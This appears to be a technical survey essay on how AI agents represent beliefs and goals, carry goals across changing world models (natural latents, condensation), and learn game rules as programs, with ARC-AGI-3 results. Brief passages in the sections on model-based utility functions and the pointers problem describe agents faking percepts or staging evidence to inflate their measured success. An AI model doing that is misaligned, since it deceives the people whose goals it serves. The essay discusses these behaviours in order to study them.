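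Interactivity measures how much a part's past shortens the description of its future. This is not the missing condition, although it does give a constant cell in an unchanging world a score close to zero. Suppose a part in the copy world repeats a stored random string of 1,000 bits. Describing its future takes about 1,000 bits without its past and very few with it, so the part scores about 1,000 without learning anything. An agent that has learned the copying rule and outputs 1 forever scores almost zero. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative.

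### Are the beliefs in the system or in the description?

The counter and the thermostat suggest that a system's beliefs depend partly on the observer. Virgo and colleagues accept this and build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. On their account, the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary, what the agent is trying to do and how it does it.

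In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system by attributing to it an environment it believes it is in and a goal it tries to reach at least once. They show that for every deterministic behaviour, some environment and goal make that behaviour the only optimal one. An observer can always say the system believes that any other action would permanently ruin its chances. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that something is an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a reading would often be useful, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet provide a way to judge which readings are better. One way is to compare description lengths. This reading has to include the whole behaviour in its description of the supposed environment, so it shouldn't be any shorter than a plain description of what the system does.

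Inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions can also mislead. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9, its first step succeeds and takes it to room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it ends up in room Y, where it needs action B to succeed. It can't tell the rooms apart. Its best choice is B, because if it is in room X, it has already succeeded. An observer who ignored the earlier chance of success might conclude that the agent is certain it is in room Y, even though the probability of that is 0.1.

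Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that interpretation maps assume a successful regulator without explaining how it came about. They locate agency in the system's own organisation. An agent compresses its microscopic detail into a few variables, which then feed back to constrain that detail. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because warmth has usually come before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed that correlation, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. On this view, a rolling stone has neither compression nor feedback, and the governor of a steam engine has only feedback. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki still exclude them because designers set their objectives.

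That last step makes agency depend on history. Two identical blocks of cells would differ in agency if one had evolved inside the automaton and a designer had placed the other. Both blocks would respond to every input in the same way, so it is hard to see why only one should have beliefs, though history may well matter for autonomy. Horibe and Suzuki also concede that their measures for detecting a system's own variables are external evaluations.

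The observer also can't choose just any reading. Once someone proposes a reading, the part's transitions determine whether it is consistent, and the reading with h and 1 − h swapped is wrong for every observer. Actions can narrow the choice further. Suppose the counter controls a device that buys a ticket paying $1 on heads whenever the ticket costs less than i/(i + j) dollars. At (4, 2) the limit is 67 cents, which rules out the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.54, and over all states only the uniform prior fits. But this assumes that the device is trying to make money on average, which the rules of the world don't specify.

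## Carrying beliefs and goals over to a new set of concepts

An agent states its goal in terms of some hypothesis, and it may later prefer a hypothesis built from different variables. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on how atoms move. A quantum model may have no variable for an atom, so the agent can't tell which quantum states meet its goal until it has a translation between the models. Its beliefs about the atoms have no meaning in the new model either.

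This difficulty is easy to miss in a model with a fixed list of world-states, because every hypothesis assigns probabilities to the same facts, and a goal about one of those facts means the same under all of them. But two programs that generate the same percepts may have nothing else in common, so a goal defined in terms of one may not carry over to the other.

AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only rewards, which are part of its percepts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for them. Kosoy's physicalist agents avoid the problem by attaching losses to computations, which all their hypotheses share.

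### Translating between finite models

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each percept in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The method looks for two translations. One, φ, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the other, ψ, goes the opposite way. The best pair minimises

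Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sums run over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from forecasting with the second distribution when the first is correct, added up over all starting states. The first term is small if the agent can predict the new model by translating its state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. (The printed formula has one translation too many in the percept terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version here follows the paper's text.) The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into.

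In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matches the old ends with the new ends and divides the middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The right end gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which preserves the agent's original goal.

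Other goals and beliefs carry over less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand one cell from the right end, the new fourth cell would have a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. If it was certain it was in the second of the four old cells, it now assigns a probability of 0.72 to the second of the five new cells and 0.27 to the third. The search also found several local optima, so an agent that stopped at a worse one could end up with a different goal.

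### A switch with two perfect translations

A smaller case shows that even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique goal. In the old model, a hidden switch is up or down. Pressing it changes its position, and waiting leaves it where it is. The agent always perceives 0 and wants the switch to be up.

In the new model, the switch can be at rest, on the left or on the right. Pressing it when it is at rest moves it left or right with equal probability, and pressing it when it is on either side returns it to rest. If the agent waits, a switch at rest stays there, and a switch on either side moves at random between left and right.

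| New position | One translation | Value | The mirror image | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Up | 1 | Down | 0 |
| Left | Down | 0 | Up | 1 |
| Right | Down | 0 | Up | 1 |

Each translation lets either model predict the other exactly, so both translations have a total divergence of zero, but they give the agent opposite goals. The cause is a symmetry in the old model, which stays the same if we swap the words "up" and "down". Adding a lamp to both models would rule out the mirror-image translation, if the lamp is lit when the switch is up in the old model and when it is at rest in the new one.

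De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also needs both models to have the same actions and percepts.

### Goals defined on a learned model

A designer could instead describe the goal in a way that the agent can apply to whatever model it learns. In Hibbard (2012), *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first finds the most probable model q given its history h. It then computes the value of the history as

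u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The function u_q comes from a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", which the agent matches to some structure in q.

Hibbard's worked example has three bits, s, r and v. In each round, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, except that one time in a hundred the result is flipped. The agent sees s and v, and its goal is to output a bit equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". Its percepts mostly repeat a cycle of seven, which two bits can't produce, so the agent learns a model with a third bit and matches its goal to that bit.

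This agent can also overwrite its own percepts, but it has no reason to. While it sees s, it always knows the next r. After one round of fake percepts, it would be right 99 per cent of the time, and its accuracy would fall towards 1/2 if it kept faking them. An agent that receives its reward as a percept would have a strong reason to fake that percept.

The weak point is matching the specification to a variable in the learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that it may fit none, or several. The agent must also choose between models. A model that stores whether r and s differ, instead of r itself, makes exactly the same predictions, and its unobserved bit fits the specification just as well. The agent arrives at r only because it prefers short programs.

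### Goals about things that may not exist

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty, borrowing its name from Demski. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. They also care about the variables' true values, not only their own estimates. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied by a false belief that they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable.

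An assistant that wants to help this person has no good option, because the person's model would lead it to make the same mistakes, and the person's goal isn't defined in a better model. If the assistant maximised the person's own estimate of how well the goal is met, it would be rewarded for faking evidence, for example by staging a convincing haunting. It also can't learn the person's values just by watching what they do, because choices reveal little about how someone values things they can't affect. With recursive causal models, an agent can value variables it will never compute, such as the happiness of people it will never meet.

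The agent that explained a fair coin's tosses by a nonexistent hidden switch has the same problem. If it had wanted the switch to be up, no state of the world would have counted as success.

Many latent variables do seem to correspond to something in the world, though. In Wentworth's example, an observer who examines one tree learns something about others, and an alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern.

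### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's variable Λ also satisfies redundancy if she can work it out from either quantity alone, that is, if Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem is that Alice can recover her variable from every mediating variable Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

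The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) still always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if she can work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

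If g recovers Alice's variable Λ from Bob's variable Λ_B, then Alice's goal U(Λ) becomes U(g(Λ_B)) in Bob's model, and her beliefs translate the same way. Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after it changes its model. A scientist who states results in terms of natural latents therefore knows that those results will carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and fully explains the connection between them.

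### A biased die

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of rolling a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Suppose the die is either fair or loaded, with equal probability, and a loaded die shows a six half the time and the other faces equally often. The rolls are independent once we know the type, so the type satisfies mediation exactly. Redundancy depends on how we group the rolls. A single roll reduces our uncertainty about the type from 1 bit to 0.91 bits on average. If X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ the last 500, each half leaves less than 10^(−14) bits.

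Suppose Alice's model includes the type of die, fair or loaded. Bob has no such variable and predicts the second half of the rolls from the number of sixes in the first. Alice can translate Bob's count into a die type, because 159 or more sixes in the first half mean that the die is almost certainly loaded. But she can't recover his exact count from the type, because a fair die gives about 83 sixes in 500 rolls, typically varying by about 8 either way.

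The conditions usually hold only approximately. If Bob's variable violates mediation by at most ε₁ bits, and each half leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's variable is the median of the first 1,000 flips, which is whichever side came up more often. Another 1,000 flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from biases near 1/2. The bias, which is Bob's variable, therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

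### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. In the copy world with random actions, the bit that the action and percept share is a natural latent. If noise flips one percept in ten, no exact natural latent exists. A constant latent leaves the 0.53 bits of information shared by the action and percept unexplained. Using the action as the latent explains all of that information, but the percept leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the action.

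The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and its conclusion can fail badly if their predictions differ even slightly. Wentworth and Lorell showed this in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In terms of the copy world, suppose an agent outputs a million random bits and receives a million percepts. Alice is almost certain that the percepts copy the actions, Bob is almost certain that they are separate coin tosses, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50). About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is a constant, and each satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

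A reader replied that this may be how concepts ought to behave, since one short paper can overturn a theory. That seems right for a single agent that changes its mind, but it doesn't help two agents who need to understand each other now. A different construction partly repairs the problem by using a fresh random draw of each quantity given the other as the latent. Alice and Bob then differ by only about 100 bits, on average, on what a given value implies about the actions and percepts. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* adds that if a latent over a mixture of several models stays approximately natural whatever the models' weights, it is approximately natural in each model.

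### Condensation

Natural latents treat everything the observations share as one variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many variables, each relevant to a different group of observations. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. A clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with any of those tags. Ordinary compression minimises the total length of the notebooks, whereas condensation minimises how much the clerk has to fetch.

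The questions correspond to given variables Xᵢ and the notebooks to latent variables. Let Y_S be the notebook tagged with exactly the set of questions S. The notebooks tagged with question i must together determine Xᵢ. The cost of a set of questions Q is

Σ H(Y_S | all notebooks whose tags include S and more)

where the sum runs over all sets S that overlap Q, and H is the average number of bits needed to record a variable. The cost can never be less than H(X_Q), the bits needed for the answers themselves. If it equals this minimum for every Q, the condensation is perfect.

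In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin toss sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Specifying the topic takes one bit, and so does specifying each word once the topic is known.

| Notebooks | One word | Two words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
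| One compressed notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed notebook has the shortest possible total length, but it uses more space than necessary for single words. Only the arrangement with the topic under all three tags reaches the minimum in every case.

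Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same given variables agree with one another. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), this means that if the notebook for any set S is combined with all those whose tags include S and more, the combination in one model determines the same combination in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang also show that a natural latent amounts to a condensation with one shared notebook and a private one for each observation, so the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

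In a perfect condensation, everything in a notebook can be recovered from the answer to any one of the questions it is tagged with, as the topic can be recovered from one word. This is often impossible. Suppose a hidden switch decides at random whether the percept copies or inverts a random action. Any two of the action, the switch and the percept determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits. But any two of them are independent, so a notebook that could be recovered from either one alone would have to be empty. Storing the three in separate notebooks takes 3 bits, one more than they contain together, so no arrangement is perfect.

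Eisenstat's weaker theorem for imperfect condensations allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring variables. Eisenstat (2026) explains in *Research directions in condensation* that, in practice, the two models' variables match one to one if the latent variables belong to clearly different groups of observations. Otherwise, it may take a few variables in one model to determine one in the other. For example, two people could summarise a random walk by recording its position at different times. A position in one person's list doesn't appear in the other's, but a few entries from nearby times nearly determine it.

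Kirchner tried the cost measure on features extracted from small neural networks. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder, a standard method, achieved 86 per cent of the possible saving. Kirchner hasn't yet tested the theorem's main claim, that two good sets of features agree. The theory leaves out how long the clerk takes to work out an answer, so an agent with little computing power might organise its concepts differently.

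### Choosing what to value

*Condensation and relevance*, a later post by Demski, points out that both theories assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as instrument readings, and derive agreement about the concepts that explain those variables. A goal carries over only if it concerns such concepts, and many goals may not. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents has mostly considered gases, dogs and coins, and very rarely friendship or goodness. A reader added the example of the chair, whose many forms seem to have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

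The redundancy condition is a particular obstacle. Wentworth's post on pointers mentions the wish that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. There may be no two places where an observer could find evidence of whether this is true, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation, even if two models agree on everything observable.

Even a perfect translation can leave it unclear what the agent should want. If the agent with the switch had wanted it to be down, and a lamp had ruled out the mirror image, left and right would both count as success. The old model didn't distinguish between them, so the old goal can't determine whether the agent should prefer one. Similarly, someone who wanted ghosts to be happy and learns that there are none might drop the wish, or decide that it was really about honouring the dead. Both responses fit the same predictions, and the choice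 between them depends on what else the person values.

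## Agents that learn their world as a program, and how they perform

AIXI weighs every program, but an agent on a real computer can compare perhaps a few dozen, so it needs a good way to find programs worth comparing. Researchers have built such agents for video games and puzzles, where the rules are hidden but short enough to write down.

### The working procedure

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that follows the Bayesian recipe closely. It plays small games in which coloured squares move on a grid, and it has to discover what each colour does and how to win. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a theory, is a short program in a language for describing games. The program lists the types of object, what happens when two of them collide, what earns a reward and what ends the game. The agent can also read advice from an earlier player. If E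 is its experience and L is the advice, the posterior probability of a theory T is

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(T) · P(E | T) · P(L | T)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

Like the universal prior, P(T) favours short theories. It gives any two kinds of object a 0.25 probability of interacting, divided equally among the types of interaction. If there were ten types, each would have a probability of 0.025, compared with 0.75 for no interaction, so adding a rule for one specific interaction would make a theory 30 times less probable.

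To estimate P(E | T), the agent sets a simulated game to each past state, runs 20 simulations under T of the action it took there, and counts how often the observed event occurs. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. An event with probability 1/20 under T will not occur in any of them about 36 per cent of the time, and the raw count would then put P(E | T) at zero and rule out a theory that may be true.

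A game with five kinds of object has more than 10^20 possible theories. The agent keeps 20 of them and works in a loop:

1. It copies theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so improbable ones tend to disappear.
2. It tries to repair theories by changing one rule at a time. It accepts a change with a probability equal to the new theory's posterior divided by the old one's, or always if the new theory is more probable.
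3. It chooses a goal, such as touching or pushing an object. A goal is worth more if the most probable theory links it to a reward, or if the 20 theories disagree about what would happen.
4. It searches for a sequence of ten actions that makes progress towards the goal in a simulation of the most probable theory, and then acts.

The agent updates its theories every 20 moves, and far more thoroughly after a death or when a new kind of object appears.

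### An update with three rules

Suppose a yellow square is between the player and the exit, and an earlier player has written "avoid yellow". After reading the advice, the player walks into the square, survives, and sees it move one cell. The table shows, with invented numbers, how the player's belief in three possible rules changes over two updates.

| Rule for contact with yellow | Prior | Probability of the advice | After the advice | Probability of what happened | After the contact |
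|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player passes through | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The player pushes the square | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.87 |
| The player dies | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.05 in the first row allows for a square that occasionally moves by itself.

The player might never have made contact if it had planned with only the most probable rule. Suppose reaching the exit is worth 5 and dying is worth −1. Averaged over all three rules after the advice, walking into the square is worth 1/3 · 5 − 2/3 · 1 = 1, so a Bayesian agent makes the move. For an agent that considers only the most probable rule, that the player dies, the same move is worth −1, so it stays away and never discovers that the advice was wrong.

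Colas and colleagues' agent plans with only its most probable theory and relies on the bonus for disagreement to make it test the others, but the bonus isn't always enough. In one game, an earlier player's advice wrongly described harmless green blocks as dangerous. The agent never touched them in the first three episodes, and neither did a person who read the same kind of warning, while other players touched them five times on average.

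The agent still learned quickly, solving all ten test games within ten lives, while the median person solved nine. A deep reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error without explicit theories, solved no levels within ten lives. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that played directly, never got past one level in any game, but it is much weaker than the models of 2026. Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts the agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25.

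### Language models as a source of hypotheses

This agent extends theory-based reinforcement learning (Tsividis and colleagues, 2021), which combined planning with Bayesian inference over explicit theories and learned games with about as much play as people need. Its designers had to supply the language in which the agent wrote its theories. WorldCoder (2024) removed this requirement by having a language model write the world's rules as a single Python program and revise the program whenever it contradicted the data. PoE-World (2025) extended the approach to Atari games by using many small programs and multiplying their weighted forecasts.

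A language model that suggests hypotheses also changes the agent's effective prior. In Colas and colleagues' agent, the model uses the advice it is given to answer multiple-choice questions, such as what the yellow square does. Half the weight in each proposal comes from these answers and half from a base distribution that depends on the agent's experience and current theory. This sampling reproduces the posterior only if the acceptance rule corrects for uneven proposals, but the rule in the paper's main text uses only the ratio of the proposed and current theories' posterior probabilities.

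Suppose theories A and B have equal posterior probability, but the language model's influence makes the agent propose A nine times as often as B, whichever it currently holds. The agent accepts every change, so it holds A 90 per cent of the time. In general, if proposals don't depend on the current theory, the agent samples theories in proportion to

posterior probability · probability of proposing the theory

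The language model's guesses therefore act as a second prior, and they make the advice count twice, once in the likelihood and once in the proposals. This bias may be acceptable, because a search through 10^20 theories needs some guidance. Without these proposals, the agent's learning score fell by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent still did better with advice than without it.

The effect is stronger when a language model writes all the candidate programs. Any program it never writes has an effective prior of zero, however short that program is. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable rule, but this kind of agent can find the right rule only if the language model generates it.

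### Many small laws

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, applied this approach to a world with chance events. The test environment is a survival game in which zombies move partly at random and the player must gather wood and stone to make tools. A language model explores for a single episode, without goals or rewards from the game. The system then asks a language model to write a law for each recorded change. A law is a small program with a precondition and an effect. Each law predicts only part of the world, so a law about zombies makes no prediction about the player's tools.

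If several laws apply to the same quantity, the system multiplies their forecasts:

P(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ · φ₂(v)^θ₂ · …

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. For example, suppose a zombie can go left or right, and two laws give left a probability of 0.8 and 0.4, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The products are 0.8 · √0.4 = 0.51 for left and 0.2 · √0.6 = 0.15 for right, so the combined probability of left is about 0.77.

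The weights maximize the probability of the recorded episode. They aren't posterior probabilities, and you can't tell from a weight whether it was estimated from a hundred observations or one.

Khan and colleagues tested the method by giving each model 7 to 11 possible next states, only one of which was correct. They also counted the edits needed to turn the model's prediction into the true next state.

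| Method | Ranks the true state first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| Same laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| Same laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| One Life | 18.7% | 8.8 |

WorldCoder did worse than guessing at ranking because it assumes a deterministic world. Fitting the weights helped One Life rank states but didn't improve the states it generated. One Life picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests, which would happen by chance one time in eight. An accuracy of 18.7 per cent is low for planning in general, but the agent had only one episode to learn from.

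### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but it is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many first-time human players took, and 100 per cent means matching them on every level. At release, frontier AI scored 0.26 per cent (ARC Prize, 2026).

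Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent and completed 20 of them. Their system keeps notes in plain language, one Python program that predicts states and rewards, and a table of counts. The table records what happened each time the agent took a given action on a given type of object. If there are m possible effects and n trials so far, the estimated probability of an effect is

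(1 + number of times it occurred) / (m + n)

Suppose an agent has pushed doors eight times and considers four effects possible. Six doors did nothing and two opened, so the estimates are 7/12 for nothing, 3/12 for opening and 1/12 for each of the others. These games are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked a difference between the cases. If it finds that doors opened only when the player held a key, it splits the counts into two groups and gives each an exploration score:

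1 − (count of the most common effect) / (1 + number of trials)

The score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 with the key and 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 without it, so the agent has more reason to test another door with the key. Without the table, the system completed only 12 games and scored 58.2 per cent. It tended to repeat familiar actions and leave the decisive mechanism untested. Choosing objects at random did not make up for the missing table.

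*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no probabilities. A language model writes one program for the game, and the surrounding software replays the whole history through it and lists every mismatch. The model revises the program, searches inside it for a plan and carries it out. The software compares each outcome with the program's prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch. With Claude Fable 5, this system scored 99.2 per cent on the public games, compared with 58.7 per cent for the same model with an ordinary coding tool. With Opus 4.8, it scored 86.1 per cent.

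Zeng and colleagues also removed one part at a time and tested the results with Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop at the first mismatch | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from continuing to act after a failed prediction. In one game, the agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. After its first failed prediction, it took another 42 actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

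Schema also did well outside ARC-AGI-3. With GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, it won all 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, while the model without Schema won 19. In MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, the agent learned that the player slides on ice, and about 25,000 actions later it used the rule to plan a route through a new room.

### Where the benchmark stands

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78 per cent as the best verified score on unpublished games in July 2026. By early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

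*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the latest results, from 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent. The winner of a separate contest, in which agents had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56 per cent.

Memory accounts for much of the difference between set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. But the agents still seem to rely on program-like hypotheses. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state, though the set-up didn't require either. The offline agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2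 & 3 Agents*, keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard.

### Does the agent need a posterior?

None of the ablations directly compares a posterior over programs with a single best program. The OPINE-World ablation comes closest, but both versions of the system have only one program, and its probabilities concern the effects of particular actions. The 20-point difference is therefore good evidence that an agent should keep track of what it hasn't tested, but little evidence on whether it should keep several complete programs.

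Schema outscored OPINE-World using the same base model but no posterior, though the two papers' conditions weren't identical. One reason is probably that in a deterministic game, an observation either fits a program or refutes it. After a few informative actions, the remaining programs mostly agree, so keeping one works nearly as well as keeping twenty. Mistakes also do little harm, because the agent can repair its program and try again. A posterior matters more when the evidence is noisy or a single wrong move has serious consequences, as in the example with the yellow square.

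An agent with a posterior can also perform badly. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can discover a hidden rule about pictures of coloured blocks, such as "odd number of pieces". The agent designs a scene, predicts whether it obeys the rule and then learns the answer. It may guess the rule only after a correct prediction, and it sees at most 30 scenes. One agent keeps a weighted set of rules suggested by a language model, updates the weights by Bayes' theorem and uses them to choose new scenes. It won 13.6 per cent of its games. A vision-language model without explicit hypotheses won 44.5 per cent, and people won 73.3 per cent of the subset of games they played.

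The two agents also prompt the model in different ways, and both ran on the small model GPT-5 mini, so the result isn't evidence against Bayes' rule. It does illustrate how much depends on the proposals. Suppose each proposal has a 2 per cent chance of being the true rule. A set of 20 independent proposals then contains the true rule only about a third of the time, and reweighting can't help in the remaining cases.

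An agent can predict well and still have this failure. Scenes in ZendoWorld contain from one to seven pieces. If every number is equally common, the rule "one, three or five pieces" gives the same answer as "odd number of pieces" in 86 per cent of scenes. Only a scene with seven pieces can separate them, so the choice of scene matters. With 16 equally probable rules, a scene that fits half of them provides one bit of information, and four such scenes can identify the rule. A scene that fits all 16 provides no information. *Playing ZendoWorld* found that agents based on vision-language models mostly chose scenes that provided almost no information about the rule.

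### Other agents as programs

The same method can model other agents. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write Python programs that could explain an agent's actions so far. It weights each program by a prior that favours short programs and by how well it fits those actions, then predicts the next action from a weighted average of the best programs' predictions.

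Each program predicts a definite action, so ROTE allows for noise by giving that action a probability of 1 − ε and dividing ε equally among the others. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025, so an action that fits only one of two programs changes the odds between them by a factor of 36. Suppose a household robot has picked up a toy and may be either tidying toys into the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room. If the bedroom program is 10 bits shorter and each extra bit halves the prior, the initial odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favor. Two actions that fit only the living-room program multiply those odds by 1/1,296, which makes the living-room program slightly more probable.

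Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and a household simulator. It was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, which included a neural network trained to imitate behaviour and a system that infers beliefs and goals. It predicted people's actions in the grid world about as well as human observers did.

ROTE's programs describe other agents as fixed routines. That works well for a matching pennies player who repeats 1, 1, 0 forever, but not for one who predicts ROTE's forecast and does the opposite. The grain-of-truth problem also remains if two copies of ROTE play each other, because each would look for a short script when the other player is a language model with a set of weighted programs. ROTE avoids the problem in practice because people and robots doing household chores are rarely trying to outguess their observer.

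### How far this is from the theory

| System | What it keeps | What it does when its hypotheses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Social-learning agent | 20 weighted theories | Changes one rule at a time within a fixed language |
| One Life | One set of laws with fitted weights | Lowers the weights of bad laws |
| OPINE-World | One program, effect counts and notes | Looks for a missing distinction and rewrites the program |
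| Schema | One program and the full history | Stops the plan and rewrites the program |
| Bayesian agent in ZendoWorld | A weighted set of rules | Depends on new suggestions from a language model |
| ROTE | A weighted set of programs | Treats unexplained actions as noise |

None of these systems has hypotheses about its own computation. The game programs take the agent's action as an input from outside, as AIXI's environments do. They can describe the death of the player's character, but this does not affect the computer that runs the agent, and the agent starts its next life with its beliefs intact. One Life fits its laws to a recording after the episode, so a death in the game does not interrupt the fitting. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so an agent can think for as long as its budget allows without changing the game. Applying ROTE to an agent's own past behaviour could give a rough version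 of Self-AIXI's self-model, but a short script of the agent's habits would leave out the language model that produces most of its decisions.

In these games, an agent can have a program for the rules without knowing all its consequences, even though the programs are short and fast. In one level, a version of Schema without search had a program that passed all 252 checks against the history, but it took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the complete system, because it hadn't worked out what followed from the rules. Search helps, but if it runs out of time, the agent learns only that it found no plan within the limit. None of the systems assigns a probability to the result of an unfinished calculation, as a logical inductor would, so the language model has to judge informally whether to keep searching.

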